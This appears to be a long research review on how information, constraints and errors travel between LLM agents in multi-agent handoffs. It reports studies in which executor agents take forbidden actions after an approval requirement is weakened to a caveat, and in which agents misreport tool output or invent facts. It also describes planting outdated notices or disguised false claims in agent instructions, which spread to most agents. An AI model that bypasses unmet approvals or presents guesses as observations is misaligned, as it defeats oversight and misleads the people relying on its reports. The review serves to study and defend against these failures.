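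The count of disclosed facts can miss paraphrases, because it treats a fact as disclosed only when at least 60 per cent of the fact's content words appear in the holder's message. Before training, Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 64.6 per cent of runs, although only 24.5 per cent of private facts were counted as disclosed. Either the count missed many disclosures or a few facts were often enough for a correct choice. The count is still the better evidence that agents sent more after training, because it applies the same test before and after.

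Ignored input is easier to judge from a conversation, because it shows both the message and the response. The training also directly rewarded answers that used received ratings. Because agents disclosed more, their teammates had more information that they could ignore, so the fall from 26.3 to 22.8 per cent probably reflects better use of what they received. The change is still modest, and the rates come without margins of error.

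### Doing a finished job again

Even a handoff that records everything correctly can fail. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), one model starts a task and another takes it over. In 386 of the tasks, the models use a simulated order service. The second model gets either the latest part of the transcript or a structured note of the same length, which GPT-4.1 wrote to record the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

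In one case, the first agent had already updated the address on an order, and only a final report remained. Both the transcript and the note recorded this. Given the note, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and submitted the report. Given the same note, Qwen 3.5 Plus updated the address again and never submitted the report, although it submitted one when given the transcript. DeepSeek V3.2 also repeated the update when given the note.

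Such repeats were rare. In 19 tasks, both the note and the transcript explicitly recorded the update and the new address. Six models took over each task, making 114 runs with each version. Models repeated the update in two runs with the note, both on this one order, and in none with the transcript. Repeating an address update does little harm, but the same mistake with a payment could be costly.

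Across all the order tasks, the notes raised the share of runs that correctly reported completed actions from 77.3 to 87.3 per cent. The share with at most one attempted update barely changed, from 95.5 to 95.3 per cent. This share had little room to improve because it also counts updates by the first agent, which had already made more than one update in 90 of the 2,316 runs. Those runs account for most of the failures. When the first agent had made exactly one update, receivers tried another in 14 of 2,172 runs with the transcript and 18 with the note.

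Working out which information is still current seems to be a more common problem. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9 per cent of the benchmark's 739 continuation tasks when it received the full history and had to work out what earlier steps had settled and what later ones had changed. When it received the expected final state directly, it met every requirement in 85.3 per cent.

A good note helps, but the same note doesn't suit every receiver. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1 per cent of tasks with the structured note and 42.8 per cent with a prose summary, though the length limit cut off some of the summaries. On the order tasks, Kimi K2's average score was 9.4 points lower with the note than with the transcript.

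### Matching the remedy to the failure

When agents don't send facts, the surest remedy is to have software forward them, so that no agent has to judge what will matter. In HiddenBench, this worked much better than telling agents to share everything, although the two tests used different sets of tasks. When there is too much to forward, requiring agents to exchange facts or asking them a specific question can bring out some of the missing information. Training can also get agents to share more, but the trained Qwen3-8B agents still left out about a quarter of their private facts.

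Forwarding more information won't help an agent that already has the fact it needs but doesn't act on it. It is better to make the receiver recompute the answer before accepting it. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, found that accuracy fell when they removed reasoning or verification from agents' messages. In the best result, requiring the missing content recovered 86.2 per cent of failed cases. For actions that would do harm if repeated, a check outside the model is safer. For instance, an order service could refuse a second identical payment regardless of how the receiving agent interpreted the handoff.

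The full-disclosure test can also help developers choose a remedy. They can rerun failed tasks with every agent's facts in every agent's context. If the team now succeeds, the facts probably weren't reaching the agents that needed them. If it still fails, the problem is more likely to be how the agents use the facts.

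## Requirements and doubts that change strength

A handoff can include everything the next agent needs and still give it the wrong idea of how much each item matters. Suppose a reviewing agent finds that the security team must approve a document before anyone sends it to a vendor, and that the team hasn't approved it. The reviewing agent includes the missing approval in its handoff but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

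Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, use this example to separate two properties of a handoff. Semantic availability means that the information can still be found, and operational preservation means that an earlier judgment still limits what the next agent may do. The vendor handoff has only the first. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for a safety rule's loss of force, and notes that it can happen while every agent along the way appears to comply.

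Findings, by contrast, tend to become stronger or broader. In the invented drug trial, "may help" became "helps", and a result for 61 of the 240 patients became a result for all of them.

### What common checks let through

A keyword search for "approval" would pass the vendor handoff. So would a test of fact recall that asks which approval is missing.

Entailment checks are stricter, but a check in only one direction misses some errors. A recall check tests whether the summary implies the source's facts. If a summary changes "the drug may help" to "the drug helps", it passes, because the stronger claim implies the weaker one. A precision check, which tests whether the source implies the summary's statements, would catch this error. But it would pass "approval is still missing" as a summary of "approval is missing, so nobody may send the document", even though the summary omits the prohibition.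 Catching both errors requires a check in each direction, and the checker has to treat words like "may" and "must" as part of the claim.

Counting cautious words can also mislead. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summaries of them. The summaries were less cautious overall, with fewer of the hesitations of ordinary speech but slightly more formal hedges. Counting only the formal hedges would make the summaries seem more cautious than the videos.

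### From a trial's patients to patients in general

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. A text counted as "generalized" if its results included at least one of these:

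- **A generic:** a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no number or quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **A present-tense result:** for example, coffee "does not significantly increase" irregular heartbeats, where the abstract reported that it did not do so in the trial.
- **A recommendation:** for example, that doctors should consider the Mediterranean diet, where the abstract only described its results as supporting the diet.

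Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappas of 0.79 to 0.95).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized. These are the numbers for the models' summaries of the same abstracts:

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
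| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's abstract reports that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. These figures are net differences, the counts above minus the 20 for the originals. With the simple request, for example, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 abstracts and narrowed two, a net difference of 69. Only the 80 abstracts that were restricted to begin with could be broadened, so it broadened nearly nine in ten of them.

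Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. Across the models, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder if this resembles how people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test that explanation, and they tried only one wording of the instruction.

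For the full articles, the study also used human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for other experts. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a generalized conclusion. The odds of a summary containing one were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the human writers. Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in likelihood is smaller than the abstract's "nearly five times more likely" suggests. If 20 per cent of the human summaries contained a generalized conclusion, for example, about 55 per cent of the models' summaries would. The human summaries also came from unusually careful writers, and a university press office might have done worse.

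### How much of this is tense

Peters and Chin-Yee list each kind of change separately for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This almost follows from the definitions, because a generic statement is always in the present tense. For these models at least, the main measure effectively counts tense changes.

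Some tense changes probably mislead nobody, since many people would report the coffee trial in the present tense and mean only what the trial found. Others come with a loss of information. One abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. The measure counts each example once, so the rates show how often models broaden the wording, not how often a doctor would draw the wrong conclusion. It can also miss errors, since a summary that drops the dose but stays in the past tense may still count as restricted.

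Another drawback of using abstracts as the standard is that a summary can match the abstract and still overstate the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, one model's interpretation of a paper's main result was stronger when based on the abstract than when based on the discussion section.

The reason models broaden claims is unclear. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated generic scientific claims higher than laypeople and experts did, and offers this as another possible cause. The table's ranking of models is also out of date, since the newest are from early 2025.

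### Later tests of certainty

No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured how certain a claim sounds instead of how broad it is. Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

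Certainty changed in an average of 30 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's rewrites and 49 per cent of Llama 3.3's. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. For example, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Asking for a news report instead of a paraphrase raised the rate of change for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 48 to 75 per cent, partly because the model adopted phrases like "Scientists have discovered".

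Human annotators agreed poorly about which of two sentences sounded more certain (about 0.25 on a kappa-like scale). GPT-5.4-mini's judgments were closer to the average opinion than a typical annotator's were, but many individual labels must be debatable. Random errors are a less likely explanation for the overall tilt towards greater certainty, because they would go in both directions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five successive paraphrases. For the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase.

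The two papers differ on whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word, as a model does at a temperature of 0, increased changes in certainty for every model. Both results may be right, since the studies used different texts and measured different things, but lowering the temperature can't be relied on to fix both problems.

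Asking a model to preserve expressions of doubt may work better than asking for accuracy in general, but nobody seems to have compared the two requests on the same texts. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models write handoff summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients from 1,200 clinical documents. The documents contained 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia", which software sorted into five levels of certainty. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five phrases into definite statements. An instruction to preserve uncertain statements did not fully prevent this. The rates are approximate because two reviewers found that the software had extracted only 82 per cent of a sample correctly. In Belem and colleagues' test, prompts also reduced the changes but did not eliminate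 them.

### How an approval becomes a formality

Doctors can weigh a summary against what they know of the patient, but an agent choosing an action may have only the handoff. Sun and colleagues tested this case with simulated office requests, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, each with a condition that had not yet been met. A reviewing model received all the records and identified the problem. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate model call, the executor, chose an action from a list using the handoff, the goal and some notes, but not the policy record.

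In all 1,296 episodes of the main test, the reviewer had correctly found the unmet condition, so later failures can't come from the reviewer missing it. The full constraint had four parts: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what the agent could do meanwhile. A handoff counted as weakened if it turned the constraint into a caveat, put it off, or left out parts the next agent needed.

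| What happened to the constraint in the handoff | Episodes | Weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Summarized in a format meant to preserve its parts | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Replaced by an earlier case or exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated claims of low risk | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
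| Left for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized over several stages | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The 97.2 per cent figure represents 70 of 72 episodes. Much of it reflects ordinary omission, since the unmet condition itself was missing or weaker in 73.6 per cent of these handoffs. The repeated claims of low risk give a clearer case of a condition being mentioned but losing its force. There, 63.9 per cent of handoffs lost the instruction to stop but only 37.5 per cent lost the condition, so at least a quarter kept the condition without treating it as a reason to stop.

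These rates don't predict what would happen in an office. The tasks are synthetic, and several conditions deliberately put pressure on the constraint through deadlines, reassurances or past exceptions. The multi-stage summaries were also simulated by having one model write every stage in a single response. Sun and colleagues instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a caveat stop it, which makes a forbidden action much more likely once a requirement has become a caveat. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in 216 episodes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 58.3 per cent with its thinking mode on.

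### Safe actions from damaged handoffs

Sun and colleagues tested repairs on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened, running each through two versions of the executor for a total of 128 runs. Without a repair, the executor recognized the constraint in 6.2 per cent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. When software inserted all four parts, recognition rose to 99.2 per cent and forbidden actions fell to zero. Recognition was only 40.6 per cent when the repair left out the instruction to stop, but stayed above 90 per cent when it left out any other single part.

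A companion test used newly written handoffs and restored one part at a time. With no repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of episodes. Restoring only the unmet condition lowered this to 73.4 per cent, and restoring only the instruction to stop lowered it to zero. This is the best evidence for the distinction between availability and force, because most executors went ahead even when the handoff included the unmet condition. The executor's instructions probably exaggerate the difference between the two repairs, since the executor could mistake a condition without the word "stop" for one of the caveats it was supposed to ignore.

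The researchers also tried leaving the 64 handoffs as they were and telling the executor to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, and a stricter version of the prompt brought them to zero. Yet 95.3 per cent of the handoffs were still weakened. A developer who looked only at the final actions would conclude that the pipeline was working. If another agent later read the same handoff without the extra prompt, or the system stored it as a memory, an agent could again treat the missing approval as a formality. Testing a handoff therefore requires reading it as well as checking what the next agent did.

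### Opinions and the reasons behind them

Sun and colleagues' executor couldn't look up the policy itself, but every agent in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) had the official evidence as well as the previous agent's view. Chains of three models judged whether voters in Taiwan should recall each of 32 officials in 2025. Each agent gave a confidence score, a short reason and a stance, which the researchers put on a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for it).

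The first agent saw ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall, and the other agents did not see them. The comments moved the first agent's stance 0.171 towards recall compared with matching runs without them. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, so more than half of it had disappeared after two handoffs.

How far the later agents' stances shifted depended heavily on what the agents passed on. With the full message, their stances were on average 0.097 closer to recall than with the evidence alone. The shift was 0.067 with only the reason and 0.021 with only the stance and confidence. Written reasons therefore had more influence than ratings, but a reason can also state an opinion, so this doesn't show that the arguments themselves persuaded the later agents.

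Only 4.9 per cent of the first agent's reasons restated a claim from the comments. The agents that restated nothing still moved by 0.147, and their reasons became more negative in tone. Searching the messages for planted claims would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect.

Receiving agents also partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. In 366 handoffs, an agent received a stance that differed from the one it had reached from the evidence alone. The agent changed the inherited stance in 42 per cent of these, and on average it moved 24 per cent of the distance back towards its own. Agents copied the stance exactly in 76 per cent of handoffs when the sender was the same model, and in 53 per cent when it was a different one. The study covers one political topic and chains of only three agents, so it doesn't show whether agents in a longer chain would return all the way to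 their own reading.

The prompt may explain some of this independence, since each agent received the earlier view "for reference only" and was instructed to form its own judgment. Sun and colleagues gave their executor nearly the opposite instruction, and a short label was enough to stop it, while a bare rating had little effect in the recall chains. How much force a statement keeps seems to depend partly on how the next agent is instructed to treat the message.

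## Invented claims and how they spread

A handoff can also contain statements with no basis. Suppose an agent has to find out why a server's nightly backup failed. It opens the log, but the connection drops after a few lines. Those lines show that the disk was 96 per cent full but include no start time or error messages. The agent writes: "The 02:00 backup failed because the disk was full. The log shows no other errors."

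The agent guessed the start time because backups often run at two in the morning. It inferred the cause from the nearly full disk, which would be reasonable with a "possibly", but it recorded the inference as an observation. The last sentence misreports the tool's output, since a few lines can't show that the rest of the log is free of errors.

Another agent now has to fix the problem. In the message, the guess, the inference and the misreading look just like facts from the log, so this agent orders a larger disk. The order depends on the claim about the cause but doesn't repeat it, so a search of later messages for that claim would find nothing. The definition of adoption in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases. An agent adopts a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it.

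As with the wrong name planted in Zeng's relays, nothing in the messages gives either agent a reason to doubt the explanation. The error will be discovered only if someone opens the log again or the next backup fails on the new disk.

### How often agents go beyond the news

*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents add claims and how long those claims last. Five GPT-4o-mini agents, each with a fixed character such as a sceptical verifier or an outspoken commentator, discussed 40 short news items based on 20 Reuters reports. They held four separate discussions of each item, one each on its causes, its consequences, people's reactions and possible responses. Each discussion had four stages and started afresh from the news item. In a 17th stage, each agent privately summarized its final position in all four discussions. A claim could therefore pass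 through at most five of the 17 stages.

The researchers repeated this under nine sets of rules, from open discussion to a relay in which each agent develops an item from another agent. Language models split every statement into claims and compared them with the news and with later statements.

| Measure | Definition | Range across the nine sets of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extension rate | Share of an agent's claims that no single claim in the news item supports | 88.7–94.3% |
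| Survival rate | How fully an added claim reappears at the next stage, from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact), averaged over all added claims | 0.620–0.753 |
| Survival length | Average number of stages, out of five, over which an addition lasts | 1.39–1.98 |
| Original news retention | How fully the claims in the news item appear in an agent's statement, from 0 to 1 | 0.513–0.766 |

About nine in ten claims went beyond the news item, but these were not necessarily fabrications. The agents had to discuss causes, consequences and policies, which a short news item mostly leaves out. The extension rate was already between 76 and 87 per cent in the first stage, when the news item was in the prompt.

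Suppose a news item reports a flood and the number of deaths. If an agent has to suggest causes, "Logging upstream may have made the flood worse" is a legitimate inference. "Officials blamed logging upstream" is a fabrication unless the item reports it. Both statements count as extensions, and a true statement that combines two facts from the item may also count as one.

Separating inference from invention would also require checking whether the agent presents each addition as its own reasoning or as something it learned. The data could support this check, because the software preserves attributions and expressions of doubt when it splits a text. Jiang and colleagues warn that the discussions may contain unsupported explanations, but they give no separate rate for invented facts.

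The survival rate in open discussion, 0.680, also needs careful interpretation because it could mean that 68 per cent of additions survived intact and the rest disappeared, or that nearly all survived in part. Survival length uses a stricter test, requiring a claim to keep at least 0.8 of its content. By that test, only 21 per cent of additions in open discussion lasted to a second stage, and 7 per cent lasted all five.

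The method probably underestimates how long these claims last. The final summary covers all four discussions, but the software compares it with each one separately. A claim about policy in the summary therefore looks new next to the discussion of causes, and because it appears at the last stage, it can last only one stage.

Added claims lasted longest in the relay, where 34 to 37 per cent reached a second stage, depending on the rules. The relay's agents also had the least in common, so a claim can survive along one path without spreading through the group. Agents repeated less of the original news when the rules required minority views, opposing reasons or discussion of risks. In one method, retention fell from 0.766 to 0.513. Jiang and colleagues suggest that new details displace facts from the source when space is limited.

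The experiment used one older model to write the discussions. The researchers validated only their measure of agreement against human data, so the extension and survival figures depend on other models' untested judgments.

### An outdated notice in the first agent's instructions

Xie and colleagues tracked one known error by placing an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source in the instructions of a team's first agent. They tested six frameworks with three or four agents each, including agents assigned to review the work. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents had.

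Reviewer roles therefore don't guarantee a correction, but this test was difficult for the teams. Agents are supposed to follow their instructions, so the first agent had good reason to accept the notice. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it reached fewer than 12 per cent of final products in every setting but one, where it reached 46.7 per cent. When they worded the claim to look like a legitimate part of the work, it reached 77 to 100 per cent of final products in five frameworks, and 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. A claim invented by another agent usually looks like part of the work, so the results for the plain version may understate the risk from ordinary fabrications.

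How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks with a central manager, an error in the manager's instructions reached all the agents because the manager writes to everyone. An error that started with one worker could spread only if the manager repeated it, and it reached an average of 15.9 per cent of agents in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph.

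Xie and colleagues describe this spread with a model similar to those for infectious disease. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error at round t, then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where δ is the chance that an agent drops the error, β is the chance that reading one agent that has adopted it passes it on, and the product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. With their fitted β of 0.37 for teams in which everyone reads everyone, an agent that reads one such colleague has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the error. With two, the chance is 1 − 0.63², or about 60 per cent. Hearing the claim twice makes adoption more likely even if both colleagues got it from the same place.

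They derive an early warning from this equation. An error should grow at first if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the matrix showing who reads whom. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. For a one-way chain, ρ is 0, so the test would never give a warning. Yet in their own calibration, a marker spread through about 92 per cent of a five-agent chain, because an error can pass down a chain without multiplying. They present the test as a heuristic, and it can't show that a pipeline is safe. The marker was a meaningless codeword, so the calibration measured copying, not whether agents believed anything.

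They also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. Their evidence is that a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures show that a later correction leaves more work to redo, but not that agents were less willing to accept it.

### What the figure of 17.2 divides by what

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. They report that "independent" teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. Neither figure measures the increase in the number of false statements.

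The paper defines two ratios. The first is

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

and it comes to about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams completed 37.0 per cent of tasks on average and single agents completed 46.6 per cent, which gives 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18. Even a team that failed every task would score only 1.87.

The 17.2 and 4.4 figures are for the second ratio, trace-level amplification. Kim and colleagues use the tokens in execution traces to estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures, with a single agent set at 1.0. Teams in which all agents talk to one another scored 7.8, and a hybrid design scored 5.1. Trace-level amplification can't be just the ratio of all tokens used, because independent teams used only 58 per cent more tokens than a single agent.

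Neither ratio isolates fabrication, because a team can also fail a task or waste effort through a misunderstanding, a missing fact or a badly chosen tool. The trace-level ratio also had no significant relation to success once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between designs better than the spread of errors does, which fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on the 17.2 figure.

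*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same two figures alongside a theorem about a different quantity. If n agents each do one part of a task, each part goes wrong with probability p, and a single error spoils the whole, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. With four agents and a 10 per cent error rate, it is about 34 per cent, or 3.4 times the rate for one part. If a manager catches half the errors, it falls to about 19 per cent, or 1.9 times. The teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments had at most four agents, so this kind of amplification could not exceed 4. The figures 4.4 and 17.2 therefore measure something else, and dividing the first by the second does not show that an orchestrator lets through a quarter of errors.

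The task-level ratio is the better guide to whether a team makes more mistakes, and it varies greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and single agents 34.9 per cent, so the teams' failure rate was 0.57 times that of single agents. On planning tasks in Minecraft, independent teams succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time and single agents 56.8 per cent, a ratio of 1.92. Over all six benchmarks, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3 per cent.

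The term "independent" is also misleading. Agents in these teams work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Because no one checks the outputs, the teams' poor results are not evidence against independent checking.

### When another reviewer helps

People hope that more agents will catch more errors because, if reviewers make mistakes independently, the chance that they all miss a false claim is the product of their individual miss rates. Three such reviewers who each miss a false claim 40 per cent of the time would all miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4³).

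Now suppose that 30 per cent of false claims are impossible to detect from what the reviewers have in front of them. A reviewer who misses one in seven of the remaining claims still misses 40 per cent overall. Three such reviewers all miss

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302

so two extra reviewers lower the miss rate only from 40 to 30 per cent, and a hundred would not bring it below 30.

Reviewers who share a report can't tell from the report alone that it is wrong if it is consistent. Ten agents could read the message about the backup without any of them learning that the connection had dropped. Giving them more of the team's conversation may not help. In Xie and colleagues' AutoGen team, the reviewer read the full conversation, while the reviewer in their CrewAI team didn't read the other workers' messages directly. Every agent in both teams ended up adopting the outdated notice.

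Sharing a model causes a different problem. If a model treats two in the morning as a plausible time for a backup, another copy probably will too. Hsu and colleagues' recall chains give some indirect support for this, since agents were more likely to make an exact copy of a stance when the sender was the same model. But those chains tested opinions. None of these experiments changed only the reviewers' model while keeping their evidence the same, so it is unclear how much a different model helps.

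Agreement is weak evidence for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues scored how closely agents' claims and views matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the simpler versions of the rules, agents that had worked separately scored about 0.36. After they had repeatedly read one another's contributions, the score rose to 0.63, though they had received no new information about the news. The number of agents that agreed at the end would therefore mostly reflect how often they had read the same statements.

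Xie and colleagues compared self-review with a check on each claim. In self-review, the sender looks over its own message before sending it, so the reviewer has the same model and the same information. This kept the false claim out of the final product in only 32 per cent of runs. The claim check was software that split each message into claims and compared them with claims it had already confirmed. It sent contradictions back for correction and handled unknown claims in one of three ways:

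- **Fast:** forward them with a label saying they are unverified (89 per cent of final products free of the false claim).
- **Balanced:** look them up if they come from an influential agent, such as a manager, and label the rest (93 per cent).
- **Strict:** look up all of them (94 per cent).

The fast version looked nothing up, so most of the improvement came from the comparison, the blocking and the labels. A label restores some of what the backup message lost, because it shows the next agent which statements are unconfirmed. Blocking seems to have been essential. When the researchers kept the checks but switched off blocking and corrections, only 3.1 per cent of final products were free of the error, about the same as with no defence (2.2 per cent). Catching an error doesn't help if the agents carry on as before, which they often did in the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied.

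The checks used many tokens. Self-review used about 12,700 for each usable, uncontaminated result, while the claim check used between 21,200 and 57,600. The researchers built their own knowledge base for the lookups, and a real project may not have one that covers its claims so well.

### Tracing a failure to one step

A step in a failed run is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue would have led to success. Suppose the new disk arrives and the backup fails again. The first wrong step was writing "02:00", but correcting it would not have prevented the failure, because the other agent would still have ordered the disk. The decisive step was probably the one that recorded the full disk as the cause.

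A later agent can also fix an early error before it does harm. Most of the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues examined contained at least one error. A later step can also be decisive even if the false claim began elsewhere. If a reviewer had access to the log but approved the purchase without opening it, a different choice by the reviewer could have prevented the failure.

Some failures have more than one decisive step, or none. Correcting the first agent's message might have prevented the failure, and so might making the reviewer open the log. But if two agents separately conclude that the disk was full, correcting one leaves the other's claim in place, so no single correction would prevent the failure. In either case, blaming one agent and one step is partly a matter of convention.

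Researchers can test whether a step was decisive by changing it and rerunning the steps that follow. Because language models sample their words, one successful rerun could be luck. If 2 of 10 unchanged reruns succeed and 7 of 10 corrected ones do, the correction probably helps, but this doesn't show whether it would have changed the outcome of the original run.

Reading the log takes less work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can identify the cause of a failure this way. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and annotated each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best of their three methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

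A developer who relied on the best method would therefore look at the wrong step about six times in seven. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are fewer choices. A random guess would pick the right agent from a team of four 25 per cent of the time, but the right step from a log of 50 only 2 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not accurate enough for practical use. Both are much weaker than current models, so these figures may understate what is possible now. In their 2026 survey, Qi and colleagues still describe failure attribution as an emerging field and point out that longer runs and closer links between agents make the cause harder to find.

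Tracing a single false claim to its origin is a narrower task. Xie and colleagues' software can replay an old log, split its messages into claims and record which claims depend on which. This could show where a claim first appeared, but the tests measured how well the software contained errors, not how accurately it traced them to their origin. Even with a perfect record of origins, the developer would still have to work out which claims mattered. In the backup example, the record would trace both the invented start time and the full disk claim to the first agent.

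## Giving later stages access to the source

An agent can learn what the rest of the log contains by opening the log, but not by rereading the message about the failed backup. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses a short formula to separate the problems that rereading can fix from those that require the source.

### What a reviewer can and can't fix

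Let H be everything a planner has when it decides: the task, the other agents' reports and any records it has opened. Then

risk of a wrong decision = V(H) + e(H)

where V(H) is the lowest risk anyone could reach from H, and e(H) is the extra risk from using H badly.

Suppose a full disk is the real cause behind 60 per cent of messages like the one about the backup. Ordering a larger disk is the best decision from the message alone, but it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, so V(H) is 0.4. An agent that restarts the server instead, which would help in only 10 per cent of cases, has a risk of 0.9, so its e(H) is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A good reviewer can remove that 0.5 by pointing out the better choice. But rereading the message cannot bring the risk below 0.4, because the message would be the same whether or not the disk was the cause. Opening the log adds information to H and can lower V(H).

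Ao and colleagues tested this on eight small scheduling problems. A planner proposed a schedule from other agents' reports, and two reviewers received the same proposal and reports. The planner and the reviewer that had only the reports were each right in five cases. The other reviewer could also open the records and got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case.

The researchers also calculated the best possible decision from each set of reports. The planner and the first reviewer had already chosen that decision in all eight cases, so e(H) was zero and the first reviewer had nothing to correct. But the test was small, and it doesn't show how often planners misuse the information they have. In the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues labelled, agents often had a correction available and didn't use it, so e(H) can also be large.

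### Twelve appointments and one place short

Since a later agent can open records, a report can help by settling the decision or by directing the agent to the right record. Ao and colleagues illustrate this with a service centre that has twelve appointments and enough regular staff for eleven. Each appointment has its own record, which may list an available outside provider. Naming one such provider for any appointment completes the schedule.

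A specialist agent reads each record and can send the coordinator one yes-or-no answer, either on whether a particular provider is available or on whether any provider is. The two answers are equally short and accurate. If the agent confirms that the particular provider is available, the coordinator can complete the schedule immediately. If it confirms only that some provider is available, the coordinator doesn't know whom to call but knows which record to open.

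Suppose that each record lists no provider with probability 0.4, and each of six possible providers with probability 0.1. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| What the specialists report | Schedule complete at once | Average records to open | Most records to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve: one particular provider | 72% | 0.51 | 12 |
| All twelve: any provider | Never | 1.00 | 1 |
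| Ten: one particular provider; two: any provider | 65% | 0.39 | 10 |

The mixture needs the fewest reads on average, even though all twelve specialists do the same job and have the same odds. When none of the ten can name a provider, the other two usually show the coordinator which record to open.

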